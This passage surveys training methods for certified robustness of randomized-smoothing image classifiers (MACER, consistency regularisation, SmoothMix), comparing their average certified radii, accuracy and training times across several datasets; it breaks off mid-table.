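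With σ = 0.5 and Zhai and colleagues' settings of λ = 4 and γ = 8, an image for which G gives the correct class 90% and the strongest wrong class 5% has a ξ of 2.93. The classification term is 0.11 and the radius term is 5.07, so the radius term accounts for nearly all of the loss. Gaussian training would have little loss left to reduce on this image.

The cut-off at γ, known as a hinge, keeps training stable. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 2.5 at a probability of 50%, about 37 at 99% and about 2,500 at 99.99%, so maximising the radius without a cut-off would produce very large gradients on the easiest images. The hinge removes these images from the second term once they reach the target. With γ = 8 the target is 4σ, slightly more than CERTIFY can prove with 100,000 samples, so few images reach it. Lower targets gave worse results. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, lowering the target from 4σ to σ reduced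 the average certified radius from 0.556 to 0.455.

Zhai and colleagues averaged over 16 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.50, they report these results:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 0.491 |
| SmoothAdv | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 0.709 |
| MACER | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% | 0.726 |

MACER has a slightly higher average certified radius (ACR) than SmoothAdv. It has higher certified accuracy at small radii and keeps its accuracy on unaltered images, but SmoothAdv has higher certified accuracy at large radii. On ImageNet, MACER's ACR was also slightly higher at every noise level, for example 0.544 against 0.528 at σ = 0.25.

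Part of MACER's advantage over Gaussian training comes from its classification loss on the averaged probability, rather than from the radius term. With the radius term removed (λ = 0), the ACR on CIFAR-10 was 0.488 at σ = 0.25, about halfway between Gaussian training (0.416) and full MACER (0.556). At σ = 0.50, the classification loss alone accounts for only about a tenth of the gain, so the radius term seems to matter more when the noise is strong.

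MACER's lead over SmoothAdv is less certain than its gain over Gaussian training. Jeong and Shin, who compared the training methods later in 2020, traced a discrepancy in MACER's scores to an evaluation on 500 contiguous test images. With 500 images, the standard error of the ACR at σ = 0.25 is roughly 0.016, which is close to MACER's reported lead of 0.018 on CIFAR-10. The gain over Gaussian training is several times larger than this error.

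The savings in time are real but depend on the settings. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues measured these training times on the same hardware for all three methods:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.3 hours | 54 hours |
| SmoothAdv | 83 hours | 193 hours |
| MACER | 62 hours | 118 hours |

MACER trained for 440 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set and SmoothAdv for only 150. With 150 passes, MACER took 21 hours, but its ACR fell to 0.531, just below SmoothAdv's 0.538. The SmoothAdv network in this comparison needed a lot of compute because it used eight noise samples and ten attack steps. *MACER* lists 83 hours of training for this network and also for the SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.50, which used only two samples and should have trained much faster.

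MACER still takes much more computation than Gaussian training. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes it as raising the ACR by 10–20% for more than ten times the training computation. The ImageNet gains in *MACER* fit that range, but the CIFAR-10 gains there were between 34% and 73%.

Most of the computation in training comes from the noisy copies. Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, avoid them by treating the values inside the network as approximately Gaussian. They compute how the mean and covariance change from layer to layer, which gives an estimate of p_A at the last layer without sampling. They report training five times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as fast on larger datasets, with a small loss of accuracy. The approximations hold best for networks of moderate depth.

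### Votes and confidence

SmoothAdv and MACER both train G, but in the certificate each noisy copy counts as one full vote for its top class, however narrow the margin. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 60% on every noisy copy. The vote is unanimous, so CERTIFY returns a radius of 3.81σ with 100,000 samples, while the radius computed from G is only 0.25σ. Training on G would therefore push the network to become more confident on copies it already classifies correctly, which can't improve the certificate. It might be better to focus training on the copies the network gets wrong.

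The soft radius can also be too large. If the network is certain of the correct class on 70% of the copies and gives it 45% on the rest, G assigns it 84%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.97σ. But the correct class wins only 70% of the votes, so the true radius is 0.52σ. Maximising the soft radius therefore does not mean maximising a lower bound on the certified radius.

The strongest reply is that confidence is easy to adjust. A network computes its probabilities from a list of scores, and multiplying all the scores by a constant β makes the probabilities more extreme without changing any vote. In the example with 60% on every copy, β = 16 turns 60% into 99.8%, and the soft radius rises from 0.25σ to about 3σ. As β grows, G approaches the vote, but the gradient again becomes useless because the probabilities hardly change when the scores change slightly.

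MACER uses β = 16, but only in the radius term, because a large β in the classification term can make training unstable. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the ACR was 0.513 for β = 1, 0.556 for β = 16 and 0.517 for β = 64. The mismatch between confidence and votes therefore seems to lower the ACR, but MACER still reached more than 90% of its best score with no adjustment (β = 1). Salman and colleagues used β = 1 and left open whether a larger value would strengthen their attack.

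The certificates are valid despite the mismatch, because they hold for any base classifier. Certifying G instead would remove the mismatch, but when Zhai and colleagues compared the two on nine CIFAR-10 networks, counting votes always gave the larger radius. One reason is that a vote is either 0 or 1, so the exact Clopper-Pearson bound applies, while averages of probabilities need more general and looser bounds. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the two bounds they considered for G limit the radius to 2.52σ and 3.57σ, even if the network is completely certain on every copy.

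## 2020: consistency regularisation

SmoothAdv and MACER both use the average of the network's probabilities in place of the vote, although the certificate depends only on the votes. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, looked for a training goal that does not depend on this substitution. They chose consistency, meaning that the base classifier should give the same output on every noisy copy of an image. Their method is Gaussian training with an added penalty for disagreement between the copies. It needs no attack and only two noisy copies of each image.

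Similar penalties were already popular in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels. There, the penalty trains the network to make similar predictions for altered copies of an unlabelled image.

### From the certified radius to constant predictions

The argument starts from the same split of the error as MACER. For a target radius r and an image x with true class y, the split is:

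failure rate = P(g(x) ≠ y) + P(g(x) = y and R < r)

where P is the share of images. The first part is the natural error, and an ordinary classification loss reduces it. The second part, the robust error, is the share of images that g classifies correctly but with too small a radius.

Jeong and Shin bound the robust error by dropping the condition that the prediction is correct, which can only make the share larger. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius is below r exactly when p_A is below Φ(r/σ). Therefore

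robust error ≤ share of images with p_A < Φ(r/σ)

For σ = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is Φ(2), so an image counts against the classifier if the top class gets less than 97.7% of the votes.

Suppose the network's list of probabilities, F(x + ε), is the same for every draw of the noise ε. Then f always returns the same class, p_A is 1, and the image passes the threshold for any r. If this holds for all images, the bound is zero. Training for constant output therefore works towards every radius at once, whereas MACER needs a target radius in its loss.

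Constant output under noise is sufficient for certification but not necessary. If a network gives the top class 90% on one noisy copy and 60% on another, its output varies, but both copies still count as votes for that class. p_A doesn't have to reach 1 either, because certifying a radius r only requires p_A to be above Φ(r/σ).

The bound also does not depend on the label. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image has a robust error of zero, so its only penalty is for natural error. If the network usually misclassifies an image, making its output constant means misclassifying that image every time. This is probably one reason the method loses accuracy on unaltered images.

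### The loss

Let G(x) be the mean of the network's predictions on m noisy copies of x. The loss for one image is

average over the copies i of [−log F_y(x + ε_i) + λ × C_i]

with C_i = −(sum over classes j of G_j(x) × log F_j(x + ε_i))

The first term is the ordinary loss of Gaussian training. C_i is the cross-entropy between the mean prediction and the prediction on copy i, and λ is its weight. The method still computes the average G, but uses it as a target for the individual predictions rather than substituting it for g.

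For example, take two classes and two noisy copies, with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their mean is (0.7, 0.3). The cross-entropy is 0.765 for the first copy and 0.693 for the second, which gives an average of 0.729. This splits into two parts:

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the mean to the individual predictions is 0.118. It measures disagreement and is zero when the predictions are identical.
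- The entropy of the mean is 0.611. It measures indecision and is zero only when the mean puts all its weight on one class.

The method needs at least two noisy copies, because with only one, the mean would be the prediction itself. The divergence would then always be zero, and the network would get no signal about consistency. In the earlier of the two versions of their paper, Jeong and Shin wrongly state that the whole term vanishes in this case. The entropy remains, and for a single prediction of (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.325. They corrected the statement in the later version, in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

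### The role of the entropy

Penalising the disagreement alone might seem more natural. Two common ways to do so are the KL divergence and the squared difference between two noisy predictions. But a network can lower both by becoming less confident, without agreeing with itself any better. The following table continues the example. In its second row, the scores from which the network computes its probabilities are half as large:

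| Predictions on the two copies | Squared difference | KL divergence | Entropy | Full term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.320 | 0.118 | 0.611 | 0.729 |
| (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
| (0.5, 0.5) twice | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) twice | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Halving the scores changes no votes, but it cuts the squared difference by 61% and the divergence by 70%. The full term falls by only 4%, because the entropy rises. The squared difference and the divergence are also the same in the last two rows, although the predictions in the third row favour neither class. The full term is clearly lower in the fourth row.

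Jeong and Shin report that both alternatives often pushed predictions too close to uniform when λ was large. They compared average certified radii (ACR) on MNIST with σ = 1.00, where Gaussian training reached 1.620. With λ = 20, the squared difference reached 1.677, the divergence 1.713 and the full term 1.750. With λ = 5, the results were closer, at 1.732 for the squared difference, 1.729 for the divergence and 1.740 for their published loss. Most of the gain therefore comes from penalising disagreement in some form, and the entropy helps mainly when the penalty is strong.

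Jeong and Shin argue for their method partly by criticising SmoothAdv and MACER for favouring probabilities near 1, which a large certified radius doesn't require. But the entropy part of their own term also favours such probabilities, because it reaches zero only when the network is completely confident.

A published NeurIPS review of the paper (2020) raised a related objection, that networks with different cross-entropies can have the same p_A. A network can even lower the term while losing votes. If it gives the top class 60% on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and the term is 0.67. If it gives 99% on nine copies out of ten and 45% on the tenth, the term drops to 0.35, but the vote share is only 90%. The paper's defence is that the loss is calibrated, so any output that minimises it also makes the vote unanimous. This guarantee applies only at the minimum, which a trained network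 never quite reaches.

As evidence that their networks behave differently, Jeong and Shin took one MNIST test image and drew 10,000 noisy copies. For each copy, they recorded the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct class and the strongest wrong class. Their network's gaps were smaller than the SmoothAdv network's but varied less from copy to copy. MACER's gaps reached the hundreds. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a gap in the output doesn't determine the distance to the decision boundary in the input. But a smoothed classifier's certificate depends only on how often the gap is negative, so less variation can help even if the typical gap is smaller. One digit is weak evidence for a general pattern, and the certified radii are a better test.

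### Comparison with stability training

The penalty resembles the one in stability training, which Li and colleagues used for their certificate, but consistency regularisation never runs the network on the clean image. Jeong and Shin argue that stability training requires more than smoothing needs, because the network must do well on both clean and noisy images, while g uses only the noisy ones.

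Their CIFAR-10 results support this. Even with the best of five penalty weights, stability training had a slightly lower ACR than Gaussian training at every noise level, for example 0.521 against 0.525 at σ = 0.50. With weights of 5 or more, its accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Consistency regularisation worked with weights of 10 and 20.

On MNIST, stability training did slightly better than Gaussian training, with an ACR of 1.570 against 1.553 at σ = 0.50. Such small differences suggest that Li and colleagues may not have trained their comparison network on noise, in which case much of the gain they found came from the noise rather than the penalty.

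### Four training methods at σ = 0.50

Jeong and Shin compared the methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using the 110-layer residual network of the earlier papers and the standard settings of CERTIFY. They evaluated the networks that the designers of SmoothAdv and MACER had released. For SmoothAdv they picked the best network from the large search over settings, which is the "tuned" row here:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Training hours |
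|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 0.717 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 8.7 |

With λ = 20, consistency regularisation has the highest ACR, but accuracy on unaltered images falls from 65.7% to 59.0%. Tuned SmoothAdv loses almost twice as much accuracy but certifies more images at radius 1.5. With λ = 10, the consistency network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images and beats MACER at every radius in the table. This makes λ = 10 more attractive for most purposes, despite its lower ACR.

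The comparison also shows that, of the two older methods, SmoothAdv has a higher ACR than MACER on the full set of 10,000 test images. Zhai and colleagues had found the opposite on 500 images.

The version in the NeurIPS proceedings gives less favourable figures. In it, Jeong and Shin split the penalty into two parts and weight them separately, with λ for the divergence and a second weight, usually fixed at 0.5, for the entropy. At σ = 0.50 and λ = 10, this network reaches an ACR of 0.720 and 64.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Its lead in ACR over tuned SmoothAdv shrinks to 0.003, which is too small to matter, but its accuracy on unaltered images is still 11 points higher. Later work cites 0.720 rather than 0.737; *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021), for instance, treats it as the result to beat.

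All the CIFAR-10 scores come from single training runs, which a NeurIPS reviewer objected to because some of the differences are small. Jeong and Shin repeated the training only on MNIST, where the ACR of the consistency networks had a standard deviation of at most 0.0025 across five runs. If CIFAR-10 scores vary as little, a gap of 0.02 is real, but single runs can't show whether they do. The gain of about 0.2 over Gaussian training is far too large to be due to chance.

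### Other noise levels and datasets

Consistency regularisation can also take SmoothAdv's loss, instead of the Gaussian one, as its classification term. The ACRs on CIFAR-10 in the earlier version were:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| MACER | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.785 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.551 | 0.737 | 0.742 |
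| SmoothAdv with consistency | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.799 |

Used alone, consistency regularisation outperforms the three older methods at the two lower noise levels, and it compares most favourably at σ = 0.50. At σ = 1.00, it only matches MACER and is well behind tuned SmoothAdv.

The combination with SmoothAdv raised the ACR from 0.785 to 0.799 at σ = 1.00. Certified accuracy rose by less than one point at any radius, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 45.6% to 45.2%. At σ = 0.50 the combination gained nothing. Jeong and Shin's published loss gives a larger ACR of 0.816 at σ = 1.00, but accuracy on unaltered images drops to 41.7%, so part of that increase comes from trading accuracy for robustness. The combination also keeps SmoothAdv's attack, so training still takes a long time.

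On ImageNet, SmoothAdv stayed slightly ahead. The earlier version of the paper reports these results, with λ = 10 for consistency:

| Training | ACR, σ = 0.50 | Radius 0 | ACR, σ = 1.00 | Radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.733 | 57% | 0.875 | 44% |
| Consistency | 0.809 | 54% | 1.008 | 41% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.825 | 54% | 1.040 | 40% |

These figures come from 500 test images, so each ACR at σ = 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.04. Testing the methods on the same images removes part of that error from the comparison, but a lead of 0.016 is still well within the uncertainty. The published version gives an ACR of 0.822 at σ = 0.50, even closer to SmoothAdv, and 0.982 at σ = 1.00, further behind it. Neither version includes results for the combination with SmoothAdv on ImageNet, as a NeurIPS reviewer also noticed.

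The comparison on MNIST is clearer because the runs were repeated. SmoothAdv was ahead at all three noise levels, for example with 1.687 against 1.665 at σ = 0.50, a gap about thirty times the standard deviation of either score. Consistency regularisation therefore doesn't give a larger radius everywhere, but it comes close to adversarial training on most tasks, is simpler, and usually takes much less compute to train.

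### Training time

The consistency network took 8.7 hours to train on CIFAR-10, a little under twice as long as Gaussian training. Nearly all the extra time went into processing the second noisy copy of each image. Tuned SmoothAdv took 2.7 times as long as the consistency network, and MACER took 1.6 times as long. MACER also needed 9.4 GB of memory, compared with 2.9 GB for the consistency network, because it processes 16 noisy copies of each image.

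Such training-time ratios depend heavily on hardware and settings. Zhai and colleagues found that MACER took almost 50 times as long as Gaussian training, while Jeong and Shin found that it took three times as long. Part of the difference arises because Zhai and colleagues ran MACER for longer.

Consistency regularisation may also not train faster than SmoothAdv on ImageNet. SmoothAdv's tuned CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.50 used ten attack steps per image, but its ImageNet networks used one step and one noisy copy. This takes two forward and backward passes per image, the same as consistency regularisation with two copies. Jeong and Shin timed training only on CIFAR-10.

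The method is still used because of its speed. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which lets the noise level vary between images, uses consistency regularisation because it is the fastest of the specialised training methods and its results are still competitive.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The weight λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and radius. On MNIST with σ = 1.00, Jeong and Shin obtained the following results:

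| λ | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gaussian) | 96.4% | 79.9% | 32.6% | 1.620 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 1.741 |
| 20 | 92.5% | 76.3% | 44.2% | 1.750 |
| 35 | 81.6% | 66.7% | 45.3% | 1.654 |
| 40 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 0.432 |

The ACR hardly changes for λ between 5 and 20, so a developer need not search for the exact value. At λ = 40, training collapses. Certified accuracy is 11.3% at every radius, which is about the share of ones, the most common digit, in the test set. The network has almost certainly learned to return "one" for every image. Every prediction then gets the largest radius that CERTIFY can prove, 3.81, and multiplying this by the share of ones gives the ACR of 0.432.

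The sufficient condition has a practical weakness. A classifier that gives every input the same answer satisfies the consistency term perfectly, and at λ = 40 the classification loss is too weak to prevent this. Jeong and Shin regard the behaviour as desirable in a term that trades accuracy for robustness, since a high enough λ does produce the largest possible radius, but a developer would want to use a much smaller value.

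In the published version, the collapse starts earlier. The supplement to *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* reports 93.0% accuracy on unaltered digits at λ = 20, 73.2% at λ = 25 and 15.2% at λ = 50. With the divergence alone, accuracy was still 93.4% at λ = 50. The entropy term raises the ACR at moderate weights but seems to make strong regularisation less stable, probably because it rewards confidence before the network has learned which class to predict.

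The row for λ = 35 also shows that the ACR may be a poor guide to accuracy. That network misclassifies five times as many unaltered digits as the Gaussian-trained one but has a higher ACR. Results of this kind led Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) to reject the measure in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

The number of noisy copies matters much less. Using eight copies instead of two took about four times the computation but raised the ACR on MNIST only from 1.750 to 1.771 at σ = 1.00, and by 0.005 or less at the lower noise levels.

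To test whether the settings transfer between networks, Jeong and Shin trained two smaller architectures on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, again with λ = 20:

| Training | ACR, ResNet-20 | ACR, DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.524 | 0.494 |
| MACER | 0.661 | 0.641 |
| SmoothAdv, default settings | 0.692 | 0.671 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned for the 110-layer network | 0.682 | 0.659 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.699 | 0.679 |

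SmoothAdv's best settings on the large network did worse than its defaults on both small ones, so a developer who changes architecture may have to repeat the search for settings. Consistency regularisation kept a narrow lead with an unchanged λ. With λ = 10 and the published loss, it fell just behind SmoothAdv's defaults on both networks, at 0.686 and 0.661. It was also less accurate on unaltered images. On ResNet-20, the network with λ = 20 classified 56.7% of them correctly, compared with 63.0% for SmoothAdv's defaults and 67.0% for Gaussian training.

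## 2021: SmoothMix and training on convex combinations of samples

Consistency regularisation trains the network only on noisy copies of the training images. SmoothMix, which Jeong and Shin developed with four colleagues, also trains it on images that lie between a training image and an adversarial example for it. The idea of training on in-between images comes from mixup.

### Mixup

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2018. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

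x_mix = (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂ and y_mix = (1 − λ)y₁ + λy₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label y is a list of class probabilities. A weighted average whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 is called a convex combination. If the blend is 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture, the network should give "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%. Mixup trains the network to change its confidence steadily along the line between the two images, whereas with ordinary labels it could be fully confident in "cat" right up to a boundary and fully confident in "dog" just past it.

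According to Jeong and colleagues, mixup makes ordinary networks more accurate on new images and somewhat more robust to small attacks. Other researchers had already combined it with adversarial training. One group blended adversarial examples with each other, and another extended the line from an image to its adversarial example to several times its length. Both groups wanted to make the network itself robust, while SmoothMix is meant to make the smoothed classifier robust. It blends each image with its own adversarial example rather than with an unrelated image.

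### Confident mistakes near an input

The motivation for SmoothMix was a measurement on CIFAR-10. Jeong and colleagues took a 110-layer residual network trained with σ = 0.50 and attacked its smoothed classifier on the test images, allowing changes of increasing ℓ2 norm. They then recorded the average vote share of the correct class and of the strongest wrong class:

| Permitted change | Correct class | Strongest wrong class |
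|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 82.0% |

Most of the votes go to a single wrong class, even though the attack only tries to lower the probability of the correct class and could have scattered them over the nine others. At distance 5, this wrong class has 82.0% of the votes, compared with 66.4% for the correct class on the unaltered images. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the 66.4% includes images that the classifier gets wrong even without the attack, while the 82.0% always refers to whichever wrong class got the most votes.

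Some of the attacked images look like another class, and the classifier's confidence is reasonable there. Others have lost the features of their original class without gaining those of a new one, so there is no basis for a confident prediction.

Jeong and colleagues suspect that such points reduce the certified radius of the original image, because a confident wrong answer has a large robust region of its own. Taken literally, this explanation doesn't work at the distances in the table. If a point at distance d has a wrong class with certified radius r, the radius at the original image can be at most d − r. At σ = 0.50, a vote share of 82.0% gives r = 0.46, so a point at distance 5 would only limit the radius to 4.54, and CERTIFY can't return more than 1.91 at this noise level. A point at distance 2 with a share of 59.5% would limit the radius to 1.88, just below that maximum.

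The confident mistakes matter more as a sign of a problem at the original image than in themselves. If the wrong class starts gaining votes close to the original image and keeps gaining them along the path to the mistake, it probably takes votes from the correct class at the original image too. SmoothMix tries to correct the network's behaviour along this path.

### One training step

For an image x with true class y, SmoothMix works as follows:

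1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise and a mixing weight λ, which is uniform between 0 and ½.
2. Starting from x, take T steps of equal length. Each step follows the direction that most increases −log G_y, where G is the soft-smoothed classifier, estimated from the m noisy copies. Call the end point x̃.
3. Form the mixed image (1 − λ)x + λx̃ and give it the label (1 − λ)G(x) + λu, where u assigns the same probability to every class.
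4. Add the noise samples to both x and the mixed image, and minimise

L(x, y) + η × L(x_mix, y_mix)

where L is the average cross-entropy over the noisy copies and η is the weight of the added loss.

Step 2 uses the search from SmoothAdv without its rule of moving the image back whenever it leaves a ball of fixed radius. Jeong and colleagues consider that ball too restrictive for images whose certified radius under g is already larger. Their formal objective penalizes distance, but they drop the penalty in practice because taking T steps of fixed length already limits how far the image can move.

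Suppose there are ten classes, G gives the correct class 0.7 at x, and λ = 0.4. The correct class then has a target of

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

If the runner-up has 0.2 at x, its target is 0.16, and the other eight classes share the remaining 0.38. The correct class still leads by a wide margin. It leads whenever G is right at x, because adding the same amount to every class doesn't change their order. SmoothMix therefore trains the network to keep the same prediction along the first half of the path, with decreasing confidence. SmoothAdv trains the network to have full confidence in the true class at the adversarial example.

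The added loss also penalises confidence in the correct class. In the example, suppose the network gives the runner-up 60% and the correct class 10% at the mixed image, with the rest spread evenly. The cross-entropy is 2.39, compared with a minimum of 1.81. If the network instead gives the correct class 90% and the runner-up 5%, the cross-entropy is 2.46. The loss is about the same even though the vote changes from the wrong class to the right one. The certified radius depends only on votes, so part of what SmoothMix penalises is not directly connected to it.

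The mixing weight is capped at ½ because some end points still look like the original class. Labelling these with the uniform distribution would train the network to give low-confidence predictions on images it should recognise.

A one-step variant replaces x with the point reached after the first step and keeps the true label y. This adds a weak form of SmoothAdv with almost no extra computation, since the search has already found that point. It usually makes the classifier more robust and less accurate on unaltered images.

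### How far the mixed points reach

On CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues used four steps, with a step length proportional to σ. Because λ is at most ½, a mixed image can be no further from x than half the total length of the steps:

| Noise level σ | Step length | Total length | Farthest mixed image | Largest radius from CERTIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.91 |
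| 1.00 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3.81 |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so with these settings SmoothMix trains the network on almost exactly the range of distances that a certificate can cover. Jeong and colleagues do not claim this match, which is calculated from their published settings, but they do say that they scaled the total length with σ because the largest certifiable radius also grows with σ.

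Most mixed images are much closer, typically less than 2σ away, because λ averages ¼ and the steps rarely follow a straight line. In the one-step variant, the line starts from the point after the first step, which increases the maximum distance to 1.25, 2.5 and 5.

The ImageNet settings don't fit this pattern. Jeong and colleagues took a single step of length 8 at both noise levels and used the one-step variant, with its starting point kept within a distance of 1 of the original image. A mixed image can be up to 4.5 from the original, more than twice the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.50. They found ImageNet less sensitive to this distance and suggest that its higher resolution may be why.

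### Results on MNIST

The differences between the methods are largest at σ = 1.00:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.620 | 96.3% | 79.8% | 32.5% | 10.9% |
| Consistency | 1.740 | 95.0% | 79.7% | 41.7% | 20.3% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.779 | 95.8% | 80.8% | 43.3% | 22.2% |
| SmoothMix, η = 1 | 1.788 | 95.5% | 80.6% | 43.2% | 23.9% |
| SmoothMix, η = 5 | 1.820 | 93.7% | 77.9% | 44.8% | 28.9% |
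| SmoothMix, η = 5, one-step | 1.823 | 93.3% | 77.5% | 44.9% | 29.3% |

With η = 1, SmoothMix performs almost the same as SmoothAdv. With η = 5, it certifies many more digits at radius 2.5 but fewer at radius 1.0, and it misclassifies about 50% more digits without an attack. The higher ACR thus comes from images that were already fairly robust.

At the lower noise levels, the ACR of the best SmoothMix networks is higher than that of SmoothAdv by only 0.007 (σ = 0.50) and 0.001 (σ = 0.25). The ACR of the SmoothMix networks had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 over five training runs, so the lead at σ = 0.50 is probably real, but it has little practical value. The comparison also leaves out SmoothAdv combined with consistency regularisation, for which Jeong and Shin had reported an ACR of 1.811 at σ = 1.00, slightly below that of SmoothMix.

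### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues kept η = 5 throughout. The following table gives the ACR, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. The last row comes from the earlier evaluation by Jeong and Shin:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.552 (75.8%) | 0.720 (64.3%) | 0.756 (46.3%) |
| SmoothMix | 0.553 (77.1%) | 0.715 (65.0%) | 0.725 (47.1%) |
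| SmoothMix, one-step | 0.548 (74.2%) | 0.737 (61.8%) | 0.773 (45.1%) |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 0.544 (73.4%) | 0.717 (53.1%) | 0.785 (45.6%) |

At σ = 0.25, plain SmoothMix matches consistency regularisation in ACR and is 1.3 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. It is also slightly more accurate on them than Gaussian training (76.6%). At the two higher noise levels, only the one-step variant has a higher ACR than consistency regularisation, so the improvement there depends on the part borrowed from SmoothAdv.

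Jeong and colleagues present the one-step variant as the best method at σ = 1.00 too. But the SmoothAdv network they compared it with used the same settings at every noise level and had an ACR of only 0.660. The tuned SmoothAdv network does better than SmoothMix on both measures at σ = 1.00.

On ImageNet, SmoothMix had the highest ACR at both noise levels, with 0.846 against SmoothAdv's 0.825 at σ = 0.50 and 1.047 against 1.040 at σ = 1.00. With only 500 test images, both leads are smaller than the standard error of a single score, so it is safer to conclude that SmoothMix performs about as well as SmoothAdv.

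### The gain from 0.720 to 0.737

The headline result of *SmoothMix* is the rise in ACR at σ = 0.50 from 0.720, for consistency regularisation, to 0.737, which the consistency network with a penalty weight of 20 had already reached. The three networks compare as follows:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, weight 10 | 0.720 | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 22.8% | 16.1% |
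| Consistency, weight 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| SmoothMix, one-step | 0.737 | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% | 19.8% |

SmoothMix reaches the same ACR as the second consistency network and is 2.8 points more accurate on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy is about one point lower at radii of 1.5 and above. The SmoothMix network falls between the two consistency networks at every radius in the table, so it looks more like another point on the same trade-off than a clear advance. Training with two noisy copies per image at σ = 0.25 also took longer, at 12.5 hours compared with 8.7 for consistency regularisation.

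Random variation in training does not explain the difference between 0.720 and 0.737. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, later repeated the CIFAR-10 training at σ = 0.50 with five random seeds and tested on 2,000 images. The mean ACR was 0.736 for SmoothMix and 0.717 for consistency regularisation, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.003. The standard deviation for SmoothAdv was 0.015, so single-run comparisons involving it need more caution.

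Jeong, Kim and Shin also tested the methods on two datasets that the SmoothMix experiments had not used. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, SmoothMix had a lower ACR than SmoothAdv at all three noise levels, for example 1.237 against 1.255 at σ = 0.50. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, SmoothMix had a higher ACR than SmoothAdv at σ = 0.50 (0.352 against 0.342) and a slightly lower one at σ = 0.25.

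On CIFAR-100 at σ = 0.50, consistency regularisation raised ACR only from 0.259 with Gaussian training to 0.275, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 36.5% to 24.3%. The penalty weight came from CIFAR-10, so a smaller one might have worked better, but SmoothMix kept 34.0% accuracy without any new tuning.

### Which parts matter

Jeong and colleagues tested the parts of SmoothMix separately on MNIST at σ = 1.00. The weight η controls the trade-off between accuracy and radius. The ACR peaked at 1.820 for η = 4 and was still 1.812 for η = 16, where accuracy on unaltered digits was 92.9%. There was no collapse like the one under strong consistency regularisation, probably because the label of a mixed image always assigns some probability to the other classes.

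Searching with one step of length 8 worked nearly as well as with eight steps of length 1, so a developer can avoid most of the search's computation. Using more noisy copies raised the ACR modestly, from 1.744 with one copy to 1.776 with two and 1.789 with four, but eight brought no further gain.

Another test limited the distance of the end point, as SmoothAdv does:

| Limit on the distance | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | None |
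|---|---|---|---|---|---|
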